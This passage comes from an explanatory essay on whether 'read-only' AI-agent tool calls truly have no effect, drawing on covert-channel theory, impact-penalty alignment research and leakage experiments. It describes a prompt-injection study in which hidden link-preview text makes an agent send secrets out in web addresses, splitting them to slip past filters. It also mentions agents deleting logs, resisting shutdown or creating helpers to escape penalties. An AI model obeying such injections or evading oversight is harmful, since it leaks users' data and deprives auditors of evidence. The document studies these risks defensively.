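In the simplest model, the machine's state is just the file's contents, which Bob can display. Bob sees "opens at nine" whether or not Alice has read the file. Reading never changes the contents, so Alice's reads don't affect what Bob sees in any history, and they pass the test.

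Suppose the machine also records when somebody last read the file, and Bob can look up that time without changing it. The recorded time is 09:00 until Alice reads the file at 10:05. Bob then sees 10:05, but would have seen 09:00 if Alice had done nothing, and one such counterexample is enough to fail the test.

The third model has no access time but does have a shared cache. Alice's read puts a copy of the file in the cache, so Bob's next read is fast when it would otherwise have been slow. If Bob had read the file first, the copy would already have been in the cache and Alice's read would have made no difference. Her read still fails the test, because the test requires every history to pass.

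| What Bob can observe | With Alice's read | Without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents only | "opens at nine" | "opens at nine" | Passes |
| Contents and access time | 10:05 | 09:00 | Fails |
| Contents and speed of own reads | Fast | Slow | Fails |

Alice's agent makes the same request in each case. An administrator could make the second model pass by hiding the access time from Bob, without changing what a read does.

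The test's result also depends on the direction of influence. If Bob can edit the file, he can interfere with Alice, because her agent sees whatever he writes. Gligor treats this as an integrity problem and gives the example of a hidden program in an accounts system that takes covert instructions from a less trusted user and prints cheques for questionable reasons. A prompt injection carries influence in the same direction, but openly. A web fetch fails the test in both directions, since it changes the server's log and its answer depends on the server.

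### Counting bits

Noninterference is all or nothing, so an access time and a complete copy of a user's email both count as failures. To measure the difference, Millen used information theory. The information that passes from X to Y, in bits, is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

H(Y) is the average uncertainty about what Y will see, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains when X's choice is known. A channel's capacity is the largest value of their difference, I(X;Y), that X can achieve by varying how often it makes each choice. Millen proved that if X is noninterfering with Y and X's inputs are independent of everyone else's, no information flows from X to Y.

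If an observer can distinguish k options, H(Y) is at most log₂ k, so one choice carries at most log₂ k bits. An agent that opens one of four links can therefore send up to 2 bits. Twenty such choices carry at most 40 bits, which corresponds to 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences. Seventeen choices (34 bits) are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number.

The options are easy to undercount. If the agent may also open none of the four links, it has five options and can send 2.3 bits. If it opens all four in an order it chooses, it has 24 possible orders and can send nearly 4.6 bits, even though it always opens the same pages. Experiments on web agents have measured what such choices reveal in practice.

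These figures are maximums for a sender deliberately encoding a message. An agent only doing its job will usually send much less, but even one bit matters if it reveals whether a merger is going ahead.

Noise lowers the capacity. Millen's example is a switch with two positions, which any user can flip and the observer can see. If the observer knows whether the other users have flipped it an odd or even number of times, its position reveals whether X's own number of flips was odd or even, which is one bit. If the other users are equally likely to have made an odd or even number of flips, the position reveals nothing about X and the capacity is zero. Between these extremes the capacity is

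C = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

where q is the probability that the others made an even number of flips. When q is 0.9, C is about 0.53 bits. The same reasoning applies to the four links. If the observer misidentifies one choice in ten, with the errors spread evenly over the other three links, each choice carries at most about 1.37 bits instead of 2, and twenty carry about 27 instead of 40.

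Millen calls noninterference "pessimistic" because X fails the test even when the capacity of the switch is zero. However, the capacity is zero only if the other users behave randomly and the observer doesn't know what they did.

Noise usually only slows a leak. Lampson noted that any nonzero effect, however small, can carry a message with a suitable code. Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, has a first-hand account of two programs that communicated by affecting each other's use of memory. Text typed into one appeared in the other a little later, with an occasional X where a character had gone wrong. The writer concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel".

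### Official limits

The US government adopted Lampson's less demanding alternative. In 1985 the Department of Defense issued the Orange Book, a standard for evaluating computers that handle classified information. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets tolerable rates of leakage rather than requiring none, because slowing a channel can also slow the machine for legitimate users. Gligor repeated the figures in his 1993 handbook but questioned the reasons given for them.

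| Maximum rate of the channel | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Under 0.1 bits per second | Ignore it |
| 0.1 to 1 | Eliminate it where possible; otherwise acceptable in most settings, with a way to audit its use |
| Over 1 | Eliminate it where possible, or reduce it to 1 or less; be able to audit its use |
| Over 100 | "High": the system hardly deserves to be called secure |

The top figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. Gligor points out that the two lower figures did not follow from any specific policy, and that the right limit depends on what the machine holds. Gligor therefore leaves the limit to whoever approves the system for a particular setting. At 0.1 bits per second, a program can leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. If the key stays in use for eight hours, Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. But a channel of 10,000 bits per second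 may be tolerable on a machine that holds 10,000 satellite images of crops, because an hour of leaking would release only about 18 of them.

An agent that opens one of four links every 20 seconds can signal at 0.1 bits per second, which is the lower limit. It too could send the key in under 11 minutes, with 32 page views. A rate is an awkward measure for an agent that runs briefly and stops, because the total amount of data sent is what matters. Gligor makes a similar point about short-lived channels, which can still be a threat if they move enough data.

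Gligor also explains when such calculations are pointless. If users can decide who sees their files, a malicious program running on their behalf can make the same decisions and release the data through ordinary requests, without a covert channel. Likewise, counting the bits in an agent's choice of links is of little use until limits on its outgoing traffic stop it from writing whatever it likes in a web address.

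None of these limits is in force today. The US standards institute's catalogue lists the *DoD Rainbow Series* (Department of Defense Computer Security Center, 1985), which includes the Orange Book, as withdrawn on 1 January 2000.

### What a proof covers

A proof of noninterference applies to a model that specifies the shared resources and what each observer can see. The first model of Alice's file read had no clock or cache. The proof that her reads have no effect on Bob is correct for that model, but it does not apply to any machine with a clock or a cache.

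Real systems can contain details that their specifications omit. Kemmerer's example system was described without a maximum size for the list of current readers, so a program could learn nothing about a file's other readers by opening it. Kemmerer noted that a real list might have a limit, and that the error caused by filling it would open new covert channels. Gligor reports that even in one carefully checked secure system, a significant amount of the code corresponded to nothing in the formal specification. Programs that share processors, memory or the wiring between them have covert channels regardless of how the software is specified.

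Filling in a model's details can also break a property that was true of the model. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* contrasts security with safety properties, which typically require that a system never do some particular bad thing. Developers have well-established ways to preserve safety properties as they turn a design into a working system, but security properties tend to be lost in the process. Suppose a design allows a reply to take either one or two milliseconds. A program that takes one millisecond if Alice has read the file and two if she hasn't satisfies the design, because each reply takes an allowed time, but the timing reveals whether she has read the file.

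Analysis can also flag covert channels that don't exist. Gligor describes an automated check of a secure operating system that could not prove 68 formulas about information flow. Only 14 corresponded to real covert channels, and people had to work out which.

A proof relative to a stated observer is still useful. SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer's theory originated, describes the theory as quite successful in supporting military security policies and the methods for verifying systems against them. Failed proofs also help, because they point to the operation at fault. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the shared resource matrix to the design of a secure Honeywell computer and compared the channels found with each method. Engineers later used noninterference to find channels in that computer's successor.

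Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to agents in *AgenticOS*, which proposes an operating system that gives an agent only the capabilities its task requires. They cite seL4, a small operating-system core, as evidence that it is possible to rigorously prove isolation for a relatively small body of code. Their own security analysis assumes, among other things, that the hardware isolates programs properly and that permission settings come from a trusted source. They aim to reduce the rate of leakage through covert channels, not eliminate it, by padding outgoing messages and controlling their timing.

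How much a proof must cover depends on how it will be used. Running file searches in parallel requires only a proof that no search changes anything the others can observe. The operating system can update a file's access time on every read, as long as no search checks it. Letting an agent fetch web pages without asking permission would require a proof that the fetch changes nothing the server's operator can observe, and that proof would fail on the server's log alone.

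## What alignment theory says about low impact

Security researchers define an effect by what an observer can detect. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, worried that an agent would damage things its designers had never thought to mention. They tried to define "change" precisely enough to penalise it in general, without listing everything to protect. Most of their measures count the options that an action destroys. Whether a leak of private data destroys an option under these measures depends on how the designer describes the world.

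### Penalising change without a list

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem of side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer could subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every accident in advance. Amodei and colleagues expected unplanned changes to do harm on average, because the existing state of a room may reflect what people want.

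Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had far more powerful systems in mind. Shutting down the internet, for example, would be one way to filter spam. Instead of adding safety clauses to each goal, they proposed that an AI should maximise

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters. The task score has an upper limit, so the AI cannot compensate for a huge impact by doing the task ever better. R has no limit.

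"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" compares the actual world with one in which the AI was never switched on. To make the second world possible, the paper imagines that the switch-on signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The AI has low impact if the world where the signal arrives is not too different from the world where it doesn't.

The fundamental difficulty, they say, is that "everything done or not done has an impact". Any choice leaves particles in different places, and the differences grow. In one of their examples, an AI serves apricots at breakfast to an unpredictable voter, who chooses a candidate partly because of them, and that vote decides an election. They don't want to count this as high impact, because many other small things could have swung such a close result. They therefore compare what one could predict with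 and without the AI, rather than the outcomes themselves.

Their first proposal is to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. Two worlds count as the same if all these quantities match. If v is one possible set of values, the penalty is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any v:

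R = max |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|

This description leaves out the positions of atoms, which always change, but includes so many other quantities that an AI could hardly take over the world without changing some of them. The designer must still choose these quantities carefully. The AI's own electricity consumption would be a poor choice because it would change as soon as the AI was switched on, but a whole county's consumption could work if the AI's share was too small to notice.

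Another proposal in the paper equates low impact with being undetectable. If nobody today could tell whether some nineteenth-century Londoner had existed, that person's impact was probably very small. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner that examines a growing random sample of the future world, and they measure impact by how large the sample must be before the reasoner can tell whether the AI was on. Of the alignment proposals, this comes closest to noninterference, but the reasoner may look anywhere, and a trace that is hard to find counts for less.

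An AI with no impact at all is useless, so the paper also discusses exemptions from the impact penalty. The simplest exempts the AI's answer. This confines the danger to the answer but does not make the answer safe. Definitions of a read-only tool call contain much the same exemption for what the call returns.

### Choosing a baseline

Later researchers worked with small simulated worlds in which they could calculate everything. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately. At each step, the agent receives

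task reward − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state of the world, and s′ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference between them, and β is the weight on that difference. With a suitable β, the reward for making an omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking eggs, but the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through a vase does not exceed the penalty for breaking it.

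The table lists the three main baselines and the trouble each one causes.

| Baseline | State compared with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | Interference: the agent gains by stopping others from changing things |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the agent gains by undoing the results of its own task |
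| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent gains nothing by averting delayed harm that it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate interference with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish is moving towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so under the starting-state baseline an agent with an unrelated task can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Under the inaction baseline, removing the dish doesn't reduce the penalty, because the customer would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

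Suppose the belt now carries a vase, and the agent is rewarded for saving it from falling off the end. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase is a deviation from the inaction baseline, and the agent keeps losing points for it. The agent does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, compare this kind of behaviour to covering up one's tracks. When an agent calls tools, its tracks are logs. If the penalty also covers reversible changes, an agent with permission to delete log entries has a reason to delete its own, which would deprive auditors of evidence.

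*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, which penalizes the agent once for each action, at the time of the action. After the rescue, the intact vase becomes part of the baseline and adds no further penalty. This baseline misses some delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would have broken whatever the agent did next. Designers therefore add rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing more, once from the state after the action and once from the state without it.

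Rollouts handle the falling vase but not every delayed effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty. The inaction baseline does give it a reason to close the door, so Krakovna and colleagues returned to that baseline. To stop the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, they suggested rewarding it for as long as the vase stays safe.

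### Measuring what an agent can still do

One simple deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the return is impossible, so an agent that has to break one vase might as well break a hundred. Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, looks at every state the agent might want to reach. Define

reach(x, y) = the largest expected value of γ^N that any plan can achieve

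where N is the number of steps from state x to state y, and γ is a discount, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If γ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If γ is 1, distance no longer matters, and reachability is the probability that the best plan ever arrives. In a world without chance, that is either 1 or 0. The deviation is then

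d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

where the sum covers all n states x. This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Because of the maximum with 0, states that have become easier to reach do not make up for states that have become harder to reach.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The formulas are

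penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

AUP reward = r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where r(s, a) is the reward for the actual task, λ is the weight of the penalty, and both sums cover all the auxiliary goals. Suppose there are three such goals, and doing nothing would leave the agent able to earn 10, 10 and 20 points on them. An action that changes these figures to 10, 4 and 22 has a penalty of 0 + 6 + 2 = 8 on a scale of 40, so the agent loses 0.2λ.

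The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Broken factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. Randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough in Turner and colleagues' small test worlds.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it can penalise an agent for resisting shutdown. An agent that people are about to switch off can improve its prospects on almost every goal by stopping them, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise this.

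The future-tasks approach, in the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, starts from a reason for caring about lost options, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. The agent receives a bonus for being able to do the next task, whatever it turns out to be:

bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i. V_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to complete task i from state s. β is the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, as if each step had a 1 − γ chance of being the last.

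In this form, the bonus encourages interference. If a person is eating, any future task involving the food will soon be impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues give a precise test for this. The agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the reward for the current task removed, some course of action earns a larger total bonus than following the baseline.

Their remedy is to add an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline so far, for example by doing nothing. Both agents attempt the future task, and whichever finishes first waits for the other, so V_i depends on the slower one. If the imaginary agent needs five steps and the real one needs three, the value is γ⁵, and the real agent gains nothing by being faster. If the real agent needs seven, the value falls to γ⁷. If the food would have disappeared anyway, the imaginary agent can never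 finish, so the real agent has no reason to save the food. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in any deterministic environment, where it also produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

Avoiding side effects is harder when events are random. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and should not break the vase itself on the other nine. It therefore needs to know what the visitor would have done each time, which it can learn in a simulation but not in the real world.

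### A toy calculation

A small example with invented numbers shows what relative reachability implies for read-only calls. The world has four possible states, in which a vase is intact or its pieces are on the floor, in a box or in the bin. The agent can break the vase and move the pieces around, but it cannot mend the vase. Transitions are deterministic, γ is 1, and the baseline is the intact vase.

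If the agent reads a local file, the vase stays intact and all four states remain reachable, so the score is 0. If it breaks the vase, it can still reach the three broken states but never the intact one, so the score is 1/4.

Suppose the agent fetches a page from a stranger's web server and puts one of the user's secrets in the address. The vase is still intact, so the score is 0 again. To register the leak, the designer has to add to the description whether the stranger knows the secret, which makes eight states. At the baseline the agent can reach all eight, because it could reveal the secret at any time. After the fetch it can no longer reach the four in which the stranger doesn't know, so the score is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking the vase still scores 0.25, since it rules out two of the eight states.

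The designer could equally have added a different fact, such as whether the server's permanent log contains a visit from this agent. Then an ordinary action like fetching a museum's opening hours rules out the four states with no such entry and also scores 0.5.

| Action | Vase only | Vase and secret | Vase and log entry | Can the stranger detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a local file | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
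| Break the vase in an empty room | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
| Fetch a page, revealing the secret | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fetch a page, revealing only the visit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

The measure separates the harmful fetch from the harmless one only in the middle column, where the designer knew which secret to worry about and listed it. The approach was meant to avoid such lists. With a coarser description, the measure does not penalize the leak. Waghmare and Sufi's R0 ("no effect") class for tools has the same gap.

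A finer description penalises every fetch and makes the leak harder to pick out. If a fetch leaves k permanent traces, and the description has a separate yes-or-no fact for each, the score is 1 − 1/2^k. Ten harmless traces score 0.9990, and adding a leaked password raises the score to 0.9995. Adding another harmless trace instead would raise it by the same amount.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that designers could give some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people's feedback. A designer could fix the example by attaching a large weight to states in which the secret is safe and almost none to those in which the log is empty. But somebody has to decide which facts are secrets and which are trivia, and for an agent that reads a user's email, the answer changes from message to message.

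### Objections and replies

Doing nothing can be harmful. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car would probably crash if the agent driving it stopped acting, so the inaction baseline compares the agent's driving with a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted in the 2018 paper that on a winding road, where inaction always leads to a crash, the agent loses nothing by spilling coffee in the car.

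In their 2020 paper, they reply that a baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe, since its purpose is to filter out events that the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a 2026 paper, similarly distinguishes a reference point for measuring impact from a standard for judging performance. The 2020 answer works well for the sushi restaurant but poorly for the car, because the agent is responsible for the steering. Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that experts know to be safe, but concede that designing one takes time and is not always feasible.

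They also object to rewarding the agent for as long as the rescued vase stays safe. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might lead the agent to ignore other side effects, and many tasks have no clear finishing point. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a causal model of the task instead. The agent should not undo the consequences of reaching its goal, such as the vase being safe, but may undo other changes, such as the open door. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a definite goal.

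Another objection is that AUP limits what the agent itself becomes able to do, so the agent may get round the limit by creating a helper agent that the limit does not cover. According to Armstrong's analysis, reviewed in *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a helper can defeat a penalty on gaining ability if the original agent does not control it, but cannot defeat a penalty on losing ability. Persuading a person to do the work would serve the same purpose.

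Relative reachability counts only losses, so a helper does not defeat it directly. Naiff and Goel argue that a helper could do so indirectly by making the agent more powerful, since a powerful enough agent can change a great deal and still keep its options open. They consider Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, which uses billions of quantities, less vulnerable because it depends on how the world has changed rather than on what the agent can do. This is a practical problem for agents that call tools, since some of them can start other agents.

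The objection that matters most for read-only labels is that an action's measured impact depends on how the world is described. Amodei and colleagues noted early on that the description chosen could determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's thought experiment in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison.

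In a more realistic example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent running a chemical plant loses points for the mass of waste it releases. It will choose the reaction that produces the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would give off mostly oxygen. The number of bytes an agent sends out is an equally poor guide to the harm a leak does.

Better prediction makes an impact penalty harder to use, because an agent that can foresee the detailed consequences of its actions will find that every action changes something, and a strong penalty will then stop it from acting at all. Designers could start with a very large penalty weight and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range of weights may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from inaction to danger, or that there may be no such range.

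Researchers have offered several replies:

- Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities averaged over all outside disturbances, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. A butterfly's worth of difference in the weather would then mostly cancel out. They knew of no working version in 2021.
- Naiff and Goel suggest learning from people what counts as a large impact. They expect this to be easier than learning people's values, because those who disagree about whether an invasion is good still agree that it is a major event. Mistakes are also less dangerous in one direction, since overestimating an impact only makes the agent too cautious.
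- *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but adjusts the weight while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often the agent violates its limits. It also allows any scoring function in place of AUP's Q-values.

The last of these deals with the choice of weight, but its guarantee depends on the quality of the scoring function, and a function that ignores web addresses would ignore what the agent puts in them. Learning from people looks more promising for leaks, because most people would recognise a password in a web address as serious. A penalty can make an agent less useful even when it targets the right harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), penalising language-model agents for favours that hurt an absent team reduced the harm, but the agents also did fewer favours.

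### Lost options and gained knowledge

Alignment theorists and security theorists both compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the future-tasks approach and AUP protect the agent's own options, whereas security theorists look at what somebody else can learn. An agent that breaks a vase in an empty room destroys an option without giving anyone information. Revealing a secret does give someone information, but it may not remove any option that the agent's designer thought to include.

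When relative reachability penalises a leak, it does so because the agent cannot take the secret back. Suppose the description includes the server's log but not what people know, and the server deletes its log entries after 30 days. Every state is then reachable again, so with γ at 1 the fetch gets a penalty of 0, even if someone copied the secret on the second day. Under noninterference, the same fetch fails as soon as the observer can see any difference.

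Neither noninterference nor a count of leaked bits distinguishes damaging leaks from harmless ones. In both information security and alignment, someone has to judge what matters before the amount of change can indicate the amount of harm.

Amodei and colleagues came close to the security view when they considered penalising an agent's empowerment, which is the capacity, in bits, of the channel between the agent's actions and the future state of the world. This is related to the capacity that Millen calculated. They found that empowerment would not quite work as a measure of impact. A button that cuts off power to a million homes provides only one bit of empowerment. If somebody nearby is writing down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment even though its impact is low. A security analyst would treat that person as an observer and the high figure as a correct measurement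 of how much the agent could tell them.

Some alignment researchers have since considered how an agent's actions affect others. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines side effects by their effect on other agents' agency. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) also includes unintended changes to what others know or believe. A robot that knocks over a "wet floor" sign does hardly any physical damage, but the next person to walk in won't know that the floor is wet. An information leak also fits this definition, because it unintentionally changes what a stranger knows. An earlier version of the paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, offers a way to avoid harmful changes of this kind in reinforcement learning, though only in some cases.

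Reading hardly features in this mathematics, because the formulas for relative reachability and AUP assume that the agent sees the complete state of the world at every step and never has to look anything up. Naiff and Goel want researchers to study agents with partial information and imperfect models of the world. In that setting, reading a password could greatly increase what an agent can do, and AUP would penalise the read even if nobody outside could detect it. This penalty might be useful, because reading the password makes the agent more dangerous in a way that no label on the reading tool would show.

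Security and alignment research also make different assumptions about the agent. Security proofs allow for a hostile program, whereas an impact penalty works through the agent's own incentives. The agent calculates the penalty from its own model of the world, which gives it a reason to distort that model, as Naiff and Goel point out. If an agent trained with such a penalty follows a prompt injection, the penalty protects the user only to the extent that the training still influences what the agent does.

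## Experiments on what web requests and choices reveal

Since 2025, researchers have given agents made-up secrets and recorded what an outside observer could learn from the agents' web requests and choice of pages. A filter that inspects outgoing requests may catch a password in a web address, but it can't catch a leak when the only clue is which page the agent opened.

### Secrets written into an address

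To preview links, many assistants automatically fetch each page's title and description and add them to the model's context, often without showing them to the user. *Silent Egress*, a paper by four eBay researchers, tested whether instructions hidden in this text could make an agent send out private data.

The researchers ran everything on local machines. The agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, and had a made-up secret in its context. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The researchers hid an instruction to send the secret, either whole or in four pieces, in the page's title, description, body or link text. They led the agent to the page either directly or through redirects. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

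The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the attack runs (88%). The rate was 88% for direct links and 89% for redirects. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, it never contacted that server. The answer shown to the user looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so a check on the answer alone would have missed those attacks.

Splitting the secret made each request less revealing. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable secret data fell from 0.967 to 0.263, a drop of 73%. Part of that drop came from failed attacks, because the agent sent something in 99% of runs with a whole secret but only 77% of runs with a split one. The paper's figure for the first three requests together is 0.158, which is odd because it should be at least as high as the figure for the first request alone. Splitting clearly helps an attacker get past a filter that looks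 at one request at a time, but how much it helps is uncertain.

The researchers then tried several defences against one of the most reliable versions of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 57% | 57% |
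| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

Warnings and tags depend on the model's cooperation, and more than half of the attacks still got through. The list of approved domains worked even though the agent tried to send the data every time. But the test was easy because the attacker's domain was not on the list. The researchers point out that a real attacker could use a compromised site that is on it.

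The results for the last two filters are harder to interpret. The agent made no attempts while the filter for random-looking text was running, so the filter had nothing to block. The researchers suggest that the model avoided such text because of the monitoring. But a filter that acts after the model has written its request shouldn't affect what the model writes.

The eBay researchers describe their set-up as favourable to the attacker, since the secret was in plain view and the system prompt was minimal. They also argue that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Later evidence suggests the opposite. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* tested planted instructions, as a comparison for its own attack, on agents running GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The instructions succeeded in 0.38% of trials. That test counted only complete,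 word-for-word secrets, whereas the eBay researchers counted any request that reached the attacker's server. Even so, the gap is so wide that newer models probably resist such crude instructions much better.

### What search terms and site names reveal

An agent can also leak private data with no attacker involved, by searching for what it needs. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,001 research tasks for *MosaicLeaks*, most of which switch between a fictional company's private documents and the public web. In one example, an agent searches the web twice for a supermarket's traffic growth in 2020, then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document. The next question depends on that number, so the agent searches for something else involving 15%. Anyone who sees all three searches can guess the supermarket's figure. The researchers gave the searches to a second model, which tried to infer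 private facts from them.

When the agent ran on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another small model, the observer got at least one private fact fully or partly right in 34.0% of tasks. Warning the agent about leaks reduced this to 25.5%, mainly because the agent searched less. Training it only to do the tasks better raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised leakage to 51.8%. Adding a training penalty for searches that reveal private information reduced leakage to 6.5%, with a success rate of 58.1%.

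The agent trained with the penalty made more web searches than the original (5.1 per task instead of 3.8), but it named the company in only 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%. The same search tool can therefore leak a lot or a little depending on how the agent words its queries.

Measured leakage also depends on which model acts as observer and judge. Gurung and colleagues repeated the measurement on 100 tasks with a different model, Opus 4.7, in both roles. Measured leakage rose from 38.3% to 52.0% for the original agent and from 7.3% to 14.3% for the agent trained with the penalty. Rates in everyday use are probably lower, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into leaking, and the observer saw every search for a task with no other traffic mixed in.

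Encryption hides search terms from an internet provider but often leaves site names visible. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested how much those names reveal to an observer such as an internet provider or a company firewall. The observer sees which sites an agent contacts, in what order and when, but not full addresses or page contents. This exposure matters most for agents that browse from the user's own machine rather than the vendor's.

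GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, contacted an average of 65 to 78 sites per prompt, depending on the set of prompts. Jeong and colleagues showed GPT-4o five examples of a prompt with its list of sites, then asked it to reconstruct the prompt behind a new list. GPT-4 graded the reconstructions for 20 test prompts from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.77 for the kind of task, 0.74 for the kind of source consulted and 0.52 for the particular subject.

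The paper summarises this as recovering "over 73%" of a prompt's functional and domain knowledge. That figure is an average grade, not the share of prompts recovered. A separate grade for overall similarity averaged only 0.42. The observer usually learned what kind of thing the user wanted to know, but less often learned exactly what it was.

Hiding some of the sites from the observer made surprisingly little difference. The grade for the kind of task was still 0.77 with only 40% of sites visible, and 0.61 with 10% visible. Knowing when the agent visited the sites did not consistently help, but seeing full addresses instead of site names raised the grade for overall similarity to 0.60.

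An observer who watches for longer can learn about the user as well as the task. The researchers simulated a week of browsing for invented people, each with 32 recorded traits, and counted a trait as exposed if the observer's guess scored above 0.7 for similarity. After three sessions, most people had 6 to 10 exposed traits. After seven, the usual number was 12 to 14, and the highest was 19. Health insurance, veteran status and employment status were the easiest to infer. Some of these results are weaker evidence than they appear, because most people are not veterans and a guess of "no" will usually be right. The researchers had also deliberately worked five traits into each person's prompts.

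Running one decoy query alongside the real one cut the grade for overall similarity from 0.42 to 0.19 but added traffic. Adding more decoys made little further difference. Jeong and colleagues consider tools that hide the traffic itself, such as VPNs, the only robust protection. But a VPN doesn't stop websites from recording which of their pages the agent opens.

### Ordinary choices on ordinary pages

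In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) sent agents shopping on Amazon and eBay for invented users. Each request mixed facts relevant to the purchase with irrelevant ones. For example, a user looking for affordable glucose test strips might also mention a divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a product or filter that referred to it.

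Over 1,080 runs, agents revealed irrelevant facts with every combination of software, model and website. In one set of runs on Amazon, an agent using GPT-4o did so 905 times through clicks and other navigation and 182 times through typing. The paper's headline finding, that agents reveal about five times as much by acting as by typing, comes from this comparison. That ratio did not hold on eBay, where the same agent revealed 28 facts through navigation and 58 through typing.

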